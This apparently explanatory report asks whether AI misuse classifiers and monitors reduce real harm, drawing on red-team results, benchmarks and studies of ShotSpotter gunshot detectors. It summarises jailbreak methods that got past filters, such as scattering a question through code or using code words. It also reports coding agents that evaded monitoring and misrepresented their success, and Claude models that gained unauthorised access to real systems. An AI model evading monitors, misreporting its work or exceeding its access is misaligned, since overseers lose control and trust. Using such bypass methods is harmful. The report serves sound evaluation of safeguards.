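# Measuring whether deployed AI safety classifiers and monitors reduce harm

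## What are AI safety classifiers and monitors, and what would it mean for them to work?

An AI safety classifier is a model that scores a prompt, a reply or a whole conversation for a defined kind of harm, such as fraud or help with a biological weapon, and may block it. A monitor is a system that reviews what users or AI agents do, either as it happens or afterwards, and flags cases for action. (An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer.) Developers of large language models run both alongside the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Users can often get around that training with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should prevent. Classifiers exist largely to catch the harmful requests and replies that the training fails to stop.

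Companies mostly publish how well these tools score on tests. Whether the tools reduce fraud or break-ins overall is a separate question and harder to answer.

### The main kinds

The simplest arrangement uses one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the reply. A harmful exchange can get past both if the prompt and the reply each look harmless on their own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the reply in the context of the prompt while the model is still writing. The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run, so they added a smaller classifier to screen all traffic first and pass on only what it flags. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The first stage can tolerate more false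 positives because its flags lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

A probe classifies text using the main language model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text, so it doesn't need a separate model to read the text. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. Their test attacks came from people who were attacking other systems, and they warn that probes might do worse against attacks aimed at the probes themselves. They also describe a risk in any two-stage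 design, where a prompt that fools the weak first stage never reaches the strong second stage.

Review after the fact is slower but can be more thorough, because no user is waiting. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a method that summarises each interaction and then analyses an account's summaries together. This can expose an influence operation whose individual messages all look ordinary. In a newer technique, the model reviews its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version in which the system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, and Claude answers with a verdict on the conversation, the kind of harm involved and a priority score for human review. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported a further tool, now in public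 beta, for business customers who do not let Anthropic keep their data. It looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

Flags can lead to account bans. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals, and overturned 42,000 bans. These figures measure enforcement activity, including bans for using Claude from an unsupported region, and don't show how much harm the bans prevented.

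Monitors of AI agents watch for misbehaviour that may come from the model itself. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default asks its user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and over time they stop paying close attention, so the company built a mode in which classifiers make the decision. The behaviour these classifiers have to catch is uncommon but not negligible. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely evaded monitoring in around 2% of them and severely misrepresented their success in a similar share.

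### From a request to a harm

Suppose a man running an investment scam asks a coding agent for a script to message hundreds of targets. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports a similar case. In September 2026, according to the article, Anthropic found a gang through self-assessment. The gang was using Claude Code to automate such scams. After a request like the man's, several things have to go right for a safety system to keep a target from losing money.

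A classifier has to be running to reduce harm. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on 133 million exchanges with its contractors. Companies also switch filters off on purpose. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report disclosed that one life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from the same kind of filter, and listed stealing an exempt customer's access key as one route an attacker could take.

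The classifier then has to recognise the request, and a script for a scam may look much like a script for a marketing campaign. If it flags the request, a person or another system has to act on the flag. Anthropic's original 2025 plan paired its blocking classifiers with more powerful ones that would search past traffic for jailbreaks. But by February 2026 Anthropic had "de-emphasized" that search for chemical and biological weapons, because it had not found the results "actionable enough to prioritize". According to 凤凰网, the system now groups self-assessment flags by organisation every night and passes accounts with several high-risk flags in one day to the safety team.

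What the scammer does next matters as much as what the company does. If the system refuses him, he can reword the request, open another account, try another developer's model or write the script himself. This is why Anthropic uses self-assessment to flag requests silently instead of blocking them. 凤凰网 reports that when Anthropic's researchers tested the technique as a live filter, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because blocked attackers learned at once which message had caused the block and tried variations. With a silent flag, the scammer doesn't learn this, but he already has his script by the time anyone looks at the flag.

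The last step is preventing the harm itself. Blocking the script prevents no harm if it would never have worked, and the company may also act too late. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes data thieves who stole a victim's AI access key and used it for roughly three weeks of further attacks, compromising a French retail chain among others. Shutting down such a key prevents later attacks but can't undo the earlier ones.

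### Counting right and wrong flags

The usual measures of a classifier concern only the step from request to flag. Take an invented sample of 1,000 conversations, 100 of them truly harmful:

| | Truly harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 9 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 891 |

Recall is the share of truly harmful cases that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 9 of 900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 89, or about 90%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly harmful before any filtering, here 10%. Real base rates are far lower. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assumed that harmful inputs make up a negligible fraction of real traffic when they estimated the resources needed to run their probes. Precision drops steeply as misuse becomes rarer, even if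 recall and the false-positive rate don't change.

Filling in the table requires ground truth, the best available judgment of whether each case was really harmful. On live traffic, that judgment often comes from another model. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment on one Claude model flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. The 78% therefore measures agreement with the stronger classifier and leaves out harmful conversations that both models miss.

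Some published figures don't separate harmful from harmless traffic, as the table's columns do. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system in shadow mode, recording its flags on live traffic without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of that traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. This flag rate is a fair estimate of the false-positive rate if nearly all traffic is harmless, but it gives no information about recall.

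### Four meanings of "it works"

A company that calls its classifier effective may mean only that it detects accurately. The evidence for this is the classifier's recall and false-positive rate, measured against labels from a source other than the classifier. An offline evaluation, which tests the classifier on a prepared set of cases outside live use, can measure both for the cases in that set. Measuring them on live traffic also requires someone to check a sample of the conversations that the classifier let through.

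A tool may also work by speeding up or improving the response to misuse. Showing this requires records of when the misuse began, when the flag arrived, what staff did about it and how long similar cases took before the tool was introduced. A correct detection can still come too late to be of much use. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January 2026, came to light only after staff identified that set in August. Finding it helped the investigation but could not have limited the damage in January.

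A stronger claim is that the tool changes what users do. To support it, a company has to follow people after a block or a ban and learn whether they gave up, rephrased, came back under another name or left for a competitor, though it usually can't see what they do there. Counting flags is a poor substitute, because a user whose flags stop may have lost interest or found a wording that the classifier misses.

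The strongest claim is that the tool reduces harm. The evidence for this, such as how much money victims lost or which networks intruders entered, is mostly outside the company. Testing the claim requires a field evaluation, which is a study of what a tool changes in live use. The study has to compare what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened over the same period without the tool. If scam losses fall by a fifth in the year after a filter is introduced, the filter may have caused the drop, or the police may have closed a scam call centre. Nobody can observe that same year without the filter, so a study has to estimate what the losses would have been, and study designs differ mainly in how they make that estimate.

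A rough piece of arithmetic shows how far accuracy is from harm. For a filter that blocks whatever it flags,

harm averted ≈ attempts × recall × share of blocked users who do not get the same help elsewhere × average harm the help would have added.

In an invented example with 1,000 attempts, 90% recall, half of the blocked users finding help elsewhere and an average added loss of $2,000, the filter averts $900,000 of losses. Raising recall to 95% would increase this to $950,000, while keeping recall at 90% and reducing the share who find help elsewhere to a quarter would increase it to $1.35 million. Test scores inform only recall, which is not the factor with the most room to improve in this example. The formula leaves out people whom the filter deters from trying and the cost of blocking harmless users.

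In its February report, Anthropic also distinguishes between the risk its models add to that from other developers' systems and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. A filter can greatly reduce the second risk even if it barely reduces the first, because it prevents more harm when other developers have filters too.

### Plausible, effective and observed misuse

The last factor in the formula, the harm that a model's help would add, requires separate evidence. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts such evidence into three stages. It concerns the likelihood of misuse and leaves out safeguards, but the stages apply well here too.

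Plausibility means that a system can do the harmful thing at least once. The usual test is red-teaming, in which paid or volunteer testers attack the system. One successful attack shows that the system can do it, but if every attack fails, the testers may just not have found the right prompt.

Performance is how well the system does the task, and above all whether it does better than the tools people already have. Uplift is how much more harm a person can do with an AI model than without it. Goldstein and Sastry cite an exercise in which students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The exercise alarmed policymakers, but it didn't compare the chatbot with an ordinary search engine, and later studies that made such a comparison had more mixed results. A trial in Anthropic's February report had a control group. Participants had two days to draft a plan in a test of biological-weapons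 capabilities. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed scored 63%. However, every participant's plan contained critical failures, and a written plan is still some way from a weapon.

Observed use is evidence of whether people actually misuse a model in a given way, who they are and how often they do it. It is the most direct of the three kinds of evidence, but many cases go undetected. Goldstein and Sastry warn that if the undetected cases differ systematically from the detected ones, conclusions drawn from the detected ones will be biased. The problem is worse when evaluating a classifier, because much of what a company knows about misuse of its models comes from its own classifiers and monitors. If a tool misses a whole category of misuse, that category will look rare.

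### Why look at police technology

Police forces have already faced many of these problems with gunshot detectors, which are networks of microphones that pick up the sound of gunfire and alert officers. Shootings are rare at any one spot, offenders can change their habits, every alert takes up a patrol's time, and claims about accuracy have often come from the firm selling the equipment. To find out whether the detectors reduced violence, researchers had to measure outcomes as well as accuracy, and evaluations of AI safeguards now need to do the same.

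Unlike a gunshot sensor, which only reports shots already fired, an AI filter can prevent harm by stopping a reply before anyone uses it. But the effect of a gunshot sensor is easier to measure. People with gunshot wounds turn up in hospitals whether or not a sensor detected the shot, so researchers have a count of the harm that doesn't depend on the sensor. There is no such count for most misuse of AI.

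## Why is a good test score not enough?

Developers test a misuse classifier before launch mainly by running it on a prepared set of prompts to count how many of the harmful ones it catches, and by having red-teamers look for ways around it. They also measure how often it refuses ordinary users and how much extra computing power it uses. A classifier that scores well on these tests may not even be accurate on live traffic.

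### How the tests work

Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses the list to write example conversations, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports tests of two versions of the first generation.

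Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype safety classifier, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which is a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a field. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of answers from a model without safeguards. After an estimated 4,720 hours, none of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. However, the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a public product.

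The other version, which the paper's red-teamers did not attack, refused much less and covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 5,681 prepared jailbreak attempts, using tricks they had kept out of its training data. Jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The evidence that people found the system hard to break therefore came from a different version than the evidence that users could tolerate it.

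Both kinds of evidence exist for the successor, Constitutional Classifiers++. Cunningham and colleagues report that red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on it. The red-teamers found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The system adds only about 1% to computing costs, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

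The improvement over the first generation is less certain than it looks. Anthropic's summary describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. But the 0.38% figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. Cunningham and colleagues measured a first-generation system that refused 0.073% of live traffic, which makes the drop about a third. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in that system in 695,000 attempts. If the two systems were equally easy to break and attempts were independent, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the new system about 15% of the time.

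Outside researchers could not test Anthropic's classifiers, so independent comparisons cover other products. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, compared five specialised products with general-purpose language models that they simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. Their benchmark, BELLS, contains 990 plain prompts, which are harmless, borderline or harmful, and more than 5,000 versions disguised with jailbreak techniques. GPT-4 caught about 87% of harmful prompts, disguised or not, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. The best specialised product, Nvidia's NeMo, caught slightly fewer and wrongly flagged 19%. Another, LLM Guard, caught about 80% of the disguised prompts but almost none of the plain ones. (The study's main table seems to have these two column headings the wrong way round, judging by its breakdown by type of harm.)

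The systems date from early 2025, so the ranking is out of date, but the study also shows how a single score can mislead. Half of the BELLS score depends on avoiding false alarms, which helped LLM Guard score 0.70 out of 1. A tool that never flagged anything would score 0.50. The benchmark is also too small to test for the false-positive rates that live products need. It has about 330 harmless prompts, so a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.05% would usually produce no false alarms.

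Google tested its classifiers on a wider range of conditions. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes mainly on short prompts, then tested them on other kinds, including prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens (word fragments). The table gives the share of attacks that three of their classifiers missed:

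| Type of attack | Simple linear probe | Google's selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Very long prompts | 99% | 3% | 6% |
| Conversations that turn harmful gradually | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70% | 2% | 9% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 48% | 42% | 21% |

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. Sending Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of cases in which the probe was least certain produced fewer errors than using either classifier alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini. Here too, the overall score is a poor measure of how well the probe catches attacks. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare. The selected probe's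 overall error is therefore only 2.6%, even though it misses 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories.

### Test prompts differ from live ones

The same classifier can get very different scores on different sets of harmful prompts. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes pre-release tests of classifiers for a more capable model. The classifiers blocked 64.6% of a public set of questions about hazardous knowledge, 72.3% of a public set about virology, and 99.7% of 10,000 disguised versions of 25 biology questions. The public sets deliberately leave out the most dangerous questions, so the lower figures aren't necessarily failures. None of these figures estimates the share of real attempts at misuse that the classifiers would block.

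The comparison with an unprotected model also depends on which prompts are tested. Without classifiers, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time on Sharma and colleagues' prepared set, but only 14% of the time on a sample of their red-teamers' own prompts. The red-teamers had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the filter, so the answers contained less harmful detail even when no classifier blocked them.

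A classifier can also do well by recognising where a test prompt came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets, several of which were entirely malicious or entirely harmless. A classifier trained on such a mixture can learn that text formatted like an office email is safe without learning anything about attacks. Fomin measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. It was 0.996 when the test and training prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when each test dataset was new to the classifier. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guardrail models. The most accurate one classified 85.3% of the full test set correctly, but only 33.8% of the new prompts that did not come from public datasets.

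A classifier can rank prompts well on live traffic and still have the wrong threshold, the score above which it flags a prompt. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection. On harmless prompts from real chatbot users, one detector flagged 12% to 27%, depending on the language model it was attached to. A threshold can also be too high for new traffic. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), one detector caught 3% of jailbreaks after the harmless traffic changed, when a threshold suited to the new traffic would have caught 25%.

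### Attackers adapt

A test set stays the same while attackers learn. Further testing of the first Constitutional Classifiers revealed two kinds of attack that got past them. Some attackers scattered a harmful question through computer code and had the model put it back together. Others had the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals. Cunningham and colleagues introduced the exchange classifier to stop both, but red-team results can't cover attacks that nobody has thought of.

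Anthropic also opened a chemical-weapons version to the public in February 2025. The Decoder (2025) reported that within six days, after participants had sent about 300,000 messages, someone had got past the filter on all eight questions. According to Anthropic, 339 people got past it on the first question, and four of them eventually did so on all eight. Those four took about 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. Needing that much time is a serious obstacle for a casual user, but a much smaller one for a group prepared to spend months on a weapon.

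Paid red-teamers may do better or worse than real attackers. Anthropic's red-teamers had a grader to tell them which answers were good enough, which a novice trying to build a weapon would struggle to judge. But they could stop once an answer had half the detail of an unprotected model's, and they had less to gain than some real attackers might. Anthropic also warned that it deployed different classifiers from those in the public challenge. The deployed ones were smaller and had to raise fewer false alarms, so they might be easier to beat.

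### Weighting failures by how often people ask

Most benchmarks include enough prompts in each category of harm to give a usable score, regardless of how often real users make such requests. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and proposed a simple correction:

expected frequency of harmful replies = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category.

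They illustrated it with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The refusal rates came from a benchmark, and the shares of real queries came from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For violence and extremism, the model refused 80.6% of requests and so failed on 19.4%. Such requests made up 0.79% of queries. Multiplying 0.194 by 0.0079 gives about 0.0015, or 1,500 harmful replies per million queries. The same calculation for all four categories gives:

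| Category | Failure rate on benchmark | Share of real queries | Harmful replies per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | about 70 |
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | about 11 |

(The last column applies the formula to the paper's inputs. The paper's own table has figures for violence and sexual content that do not follow from the formula, although its appendix agrees with the ranking here.)

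Violence has the highest failure rate, but sexual content produces about six times as many harmful replies because people ask for it far more often. The average failure rate across the four categories is 10.4% when they count equally, but 15.4% when they are weighted by their share of real queries, because the model handles the most common kind of request fairly badly.

The new ranking reflects how frequent each kind of harm is but ignores how severe it is. If a reply that helps with violence does, on average, more than six times as much damage as one with sexual content, violence returns to the top once damage is counted. Requests about biological weapons are extremely rare but could lead to enormous damage, so weighting by frequency alone would put one of the gravest risks near the bottom. The formula also assumes that real users phrase their requests much as the benchmark does, and Yu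 and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is not a representative sample of users.

Yu and colleagues extend the calculation to estimate liability for copyright violations. They multiply a 0.6% benchmark failure rate by the frequency of jailbreak attempts, the chance that a violation leads to a lawsuit and the typical damages, which gives roughly $10,000 a year for a platform with 1,000 daily users. This is closer to a measure of harm, but it depends on weaker data. For example, they had no figure for the share of jailbreaks that concern copyright, so they used the frequency of all jailbreaks.

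### A blocked reply is not a harm averted

Test scores also depend on what the graders count as harmful. Sharma and colleagues found that their most successful red-teamers had mostly exploited the grading. Some got the model to write very long answers, which earned points for their length, and others reworded a dangerous question until it looked like ordinary science. Many of these answers would have been much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest, so blocking them would have prevented little harm. Tehabsim and colleagues checked the labels from two widely used harm benchmarks by hand and found that they did not reliably identify replies that gave usable help. They therefore report how many attack prompts their detectors caught and make no claim about how many harmful replies the detectors prevented.

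Jailbreaks can also make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of very difficult science questions, and it normally answered 74% correctly. Disguising the questions with one jailbreak method lowered its accuracy to 49%, and another method lowered it to 32%. An attacker who gets past a filter this way may receive bad advice, so some of the attacks that a filter misses in a test would do little damage.

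### What offline tests are good for

Offline tests have advantages over studies of live use. They are repeatable, so a developer can run two classifiers on the same attacks. On one set of successful jailbreaks, Anthropic's older classifiers blocked 93.1% and the new ones 98.3%. Offline tests are also quick and cheap. Anthropic reports that it can train a classifier on new jailbreaks in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another hour or two. In one trial, this retraining cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, but it also raised false alarms on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. A field evaluation could take months to find either effect, and users would be exposed to the faulty version in the meantime.

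Offline tests are most useful for ruling out bad tools, because a low score on relevant prompts is a good reason to reject a classifier. A product that misses nearly every plainly worded harmful question can be rejected as a general misuse filter without a live trial. Kramár and colleagues found in testing that their simple probe missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, and they designed a better one. A high score is a reason to try a classifier on live traffic.

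Developers can also make the tests more realistic. They can hold back whole datasets, as Fomin does, or follow Tehabsim and colleagues' recommendation to measure false alarms on traffic like the classifier's real workload and report detection separately for each type of attack. According to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), the security company Sangfor builds test sets from its own live traffic, using harmful prompts that its filter missed and harmless ones that it wrongly flagged. One set contains 1,039 harmful cases and 898 harmless ones. These tests are much closer to real use, but they can include only the missed cases that somebody later found.

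## What happened when gunshot detectors were judged by gun violence?

ShotSpotter, the most widely used gunshot detector, uses about 20 microphones per square mile to pick up the blast of a gun or the crack of a passing bullet. Software estimates where the sound came from. A reviewer at the vendor, the US company SoundThinking, then listens to the recording and rejects it or confirms it as gunfire. Confirmed alerts go to the police dispatch centre with the location and number of shots, and a dispatcher sends a patrol car. The vendor guarantees that alerts reach the dispatcher's screen less than 60 seconds after detection, on average.

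SafeGrowth (2022), a crime prevention blog, quotes the vendor's promise to help "save lives, solve cases and deter crime". Officials in Kansas City, Missouri, expected faster and safer police responses, more ballistic evidence, more prosecutions and, eventually, less gun crime. In *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence*, Piza, Mohler and colleagues (2024) tested for most of these benefits in Kansas City and Chicago with a grant from the US Department of Justice.

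Kansas City and Chicago both installed ShotSpotter in September 2012. Kansas City covered about 3.5 square miles and never changed the area, so the researchers could compare more than five years before installation with seven years after it. Chicago began with about 3 square miles and expanded in stages between February 2017 and May 2018 to about 137 square miles, or 60% of the city. The list price for that coverage was $8.8 million to $12.3 million a year.

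### How synthetic control works

Police put gunshot detectors where shootings are concentrated. Kansas City's covered zone takes up about 1% of the city but had 16% of its fatal shootings, so comparing it with the rest of the city would make the sensors look harmful. Comparing the zone with its own past would attribute any citywide trend to the sensors. Synthetic control deals with both problems by building a comparison area from parts of other areas.

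Suppose, in an invented example, that a covered area gets its sensors at the start of year 4 and that two other areas, A and B, never get any. The figures are shootings per year:

| | Area A | Area B | 75% of A + 25% of B | Covered area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 8 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| Year 2 | 10 | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| Year 3 | 16 | 8 | 14 | 14 |
| Year 4 (sensors on) | 16 | 12 | 15 | 12 |

A blend of A and B matches the covered area exactly in the three years before the sensors, although neither resembles it alone. The researcher finds the weights that produce this match and keeps them fixed. In year 4 the blend has 15 shootings, which is the estimate for the covered area without sensors. The covered area has 12, so the estimated effect is three fewer shootings. The method assumes that the blend would have kept matching the covered area without the sensors, and that nothing else, such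 as a new patrol unit, arrived there at the same time.

Piza and colleagues used a version called microsynthetic control, which blends thousands of individual street segments, each running from one intersection to the next. They chose weights so that Kansas City's uncovered streets added up to the same totals as the 1,597 covered ones on 18 measures, including past shootings, arrests and poverty. The estimated effect on each outcome is then

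incidents on covered streets − sum of (weight × incidents) over uncovered streets.

The authors ran 250 placebo tests, which repeat the calculation as if other streets had received the sensors, to see how large a difference chance alone could produce. The covered zone and its control matched almost perfectly except on earlier gun assaults and robberies, where the balance table lists 1,091 in the covered zone and 460 in the control. The authors don't explain this gap, so their result for gun assaults and robberies is less secure.

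### Kansas City: more evidence, the same number of victims

The sensors sped up the police response. Piza's Vital City article, *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago*, reports that alerts arrived a median of 93 seconds before the first 911 call about the same gunfire. Patrol car tracking data showed that officers also spent less time searching. Once within 500 metres of the reported gunfire, they took an average of 267 seconds to reach the scene after an alert, compared with 391 seconds after a 911 call. The alerts appeared slower for non-fatal shootings, but that average is based on only 15 cases.

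The effects on evidence and crime, from installation to the end of 2019, were:

| Outcome | Covered zone | Synthetic control | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic evidence collected | 476 | 365 | +30.4% | +7.4% to +59.1% |
| Guns recovered | 1,939 | 1,744 | +11.2% | −0.3% to +24.3% |
| Shots-fired calls to 911 | 5,665 | 7,286 | −22.2% | −29.2% to −14.1% |
| Non-fatal shootings | 389 | 395 | −1.4% | −24.2% to +15.0% |
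| Fatal shootings | 107 | 108 | −1.2% | −25.5% to +31.1% |
| Gun assaults and robberies | 1,768 | 1,784 | −0.9% | −10.2% to +8.0% |

Police collected more ballistic evidence and probably more guns, but about as many people were shot as in the synthetic control. The intervals for shootings are wide, and the data fit a quarter fewer deaths almost as well as a quarter more, so the study can't rule out a moderate reduction. Shootings also did not change significantly in the streets within a quarter of a mile of the zone, so there is no clear evidence that shootings moved there.

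The fall in shots-fired calls is the hardest result to interpret. The journal version, *Gunshot detection technology effect on gun violence in Kansas City, Missouri* (Piza, Hatten and colleagues, 2024), suggests that departments that want less illegal shooting might consider the technology. But residents may also call less often once they know that sensors will report the shots. Counts of gunshot victims largely avoid this problem.

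### Chicago: two answers from one rollout

The federal report's results were worse in Chicago. Piza and colleagues built a separate street-level control for each stage of the rollout and pooled the results. The average covered area had 15.6 more fatal shootings, 77.5 more non-fatal shootings and 114 more gun assaults and robberies than its control, and all three differences were statistically significant.

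Most of the same researchers then analysed the rollout again with whole police districts. In *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL*, Connealy, Piza and colleagues (2024) compared each newly covered district with a weighted group of districts that did not yet have sensors. They repeated this for every stage and month and averaged the results, giving weight to how long each district had been covered. This avoids using a district that already has sensors as if it were an untreated control. The increase in shootings was no longer significant:

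| Outcome | Average difference per covered district | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Guns recovered | +12.3 | +5.5 to +19.2 |
| Shots-fired calls to 911 | +21.0 | −90.1 to +132.1 |
| Non-fatal shootings | +2.6 | −2.3 to +7.6 |
| Fatal shootings | +0.9 | −0.7 to +2.5 |
| Other serious gun crimes | +0.7 | −6.8 to +8.1 |

Gun recoveries rose by about 11%, though Connealy and colleagues caution that this may partly reflect a wider police drive to seize guns.

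The microphones probably didn't cause the increase in the federal report. By the end of the rollout, the covered area had about 80% of the city's fatal shootings, which left few similar streets to compare it with. A street-level control may therefore depend heavily on a few uncovered streets that had an unusually bad spell. Such streets tend to improve afterwards whatever the police do, which would make the covered area look worse by comparison. Districts have steadier counts, but there are few of them, and when Connealy and colleagues used only districts that never got sensors, the models often failed to produce an estimate.

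Shots-fired calls fell in Kansas City but not in Chicago. The gain in speed was also smaller in Chicago, at about 10 seconds over the last 500 metres. Neither city shows a fall in shootings.

Connealy and colleagues cite evaluations of gunshot detectors in other cities that found 24% less violent gun crime in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, and 46% fewer gun assaults in the covered parts of Cincinnati. Both systems covered much smaller areas than Chicago's. The criminologist Dennis Mares worked on both evaluations and also co-wrote two studies of St. Louis that found fewer shots-fired calls but no drop in violent crime.

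### Why faster detection need not mean fewer shootings

A gunshot detector can reduce shootings only by changing what happens after a shot. Its microphones are small and hidden, so they don't deter people the way a visible camera might. To deter anyone, the system would have to make arrest more likely, and people who might shoot would have to notice.

Gunshot detectors seem to help police gather evidence, but it isn't clear that they help solve shootings. In Chicago, the odds that police recovered a gun after a fatal shooting were 45% higher in covered areas, but the odds that they solved the case were 2% lower, with an interval from 22% lower to 24% higher. In Kansas City, the odds of solving a fatal shooting were 48% higher, but with only 109 covered cases the interval ran from 13% lower to 154% higher. A cartridge case can link two shootings to the same gun without showing who fired it,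 and police who arrive 93 seconds sooner may still arrive after the gunman has left.

Much of the extra gunfire that sensors detect also has no victim. In Washington, DC, about 0.5% of detected gunfire incidents ended in a homicide. Police can learn of many more shots without learning of many more victims.

### Judging the tool by the victims it reaches

Defenders reply that gunshot detectors should be judged by how many wounded people survive, not by whether they prevent shootings. In *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, SoundThinking's chief executive argues that the technology's core purpose is to detect unreported gunfire and get help there faster. He cites research in Washington and Oakland that found only about 12% of detected gunfire led to a 911 call.

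The main evidence is the University of Chicago Crime Lab's *ShotSpotter helps gunshot victims receive rapid first aid* (2024), a newspaper article with published code. It compares shootings on either side of boundaries between districts with and without sensors, where neighbourhoods should be similar. Victims were about 4 percentage points less likely to die on the side with sensors, compared with an overall death rate of 17%, according to a Star Tribune editorial. Across the 2,124 shootings in covered districts in 2023, that difference would mean about 85 lives saved a year. The Crime Lab put the chance of such a benefit at roughly three in four, well short of the usual standard for a research finding.

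If the estimate is right, fatal shootings in covered districts should have dropped by about a quarter, unless more people were shot. Connealy and colleagues found no drop. The death rate can also fall without any lives being saved if sensors lead police to record more lightly wounded victims. A hospital team's study of 627 shootings in Camden, New Jersey, gives the proposed mechanism some support. Police arrived in 3.7 minutes on average with an alert and 5.4 without, and they drove 36% of victims to hospital after an alert, compared with 4% after a 911 call. However, the team found no significant difference in deaths. According to WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026), Chicago never used ShotSpotter to dispatch paramedics, so any lives saved there would have depended on police officers giving first aid, driving victims to hospital or calling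 an ambulance sooner.

The claim that gunshot detectors save lives is plausible but unproven. It is much better supported that they help police collect more ballistic evidence, and a department could reasonably pay for that if its detectives can use the evidence. A review for the Manhattan Institute (2025) similarly calls the technology useful but notes that it adds to officers' workload.

### After Chicago switched the sensors off

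Chicago ended its ShotSpotter contract in September 2024. If the sensors had been preventing many shootings, violence should then have risen in the areas that lost them. In the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* (May 2026), the sociologist Rob Vargas compared the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025. In the police beats that the sensors had covered, homicides fell by 32% and violent crime by 11%.

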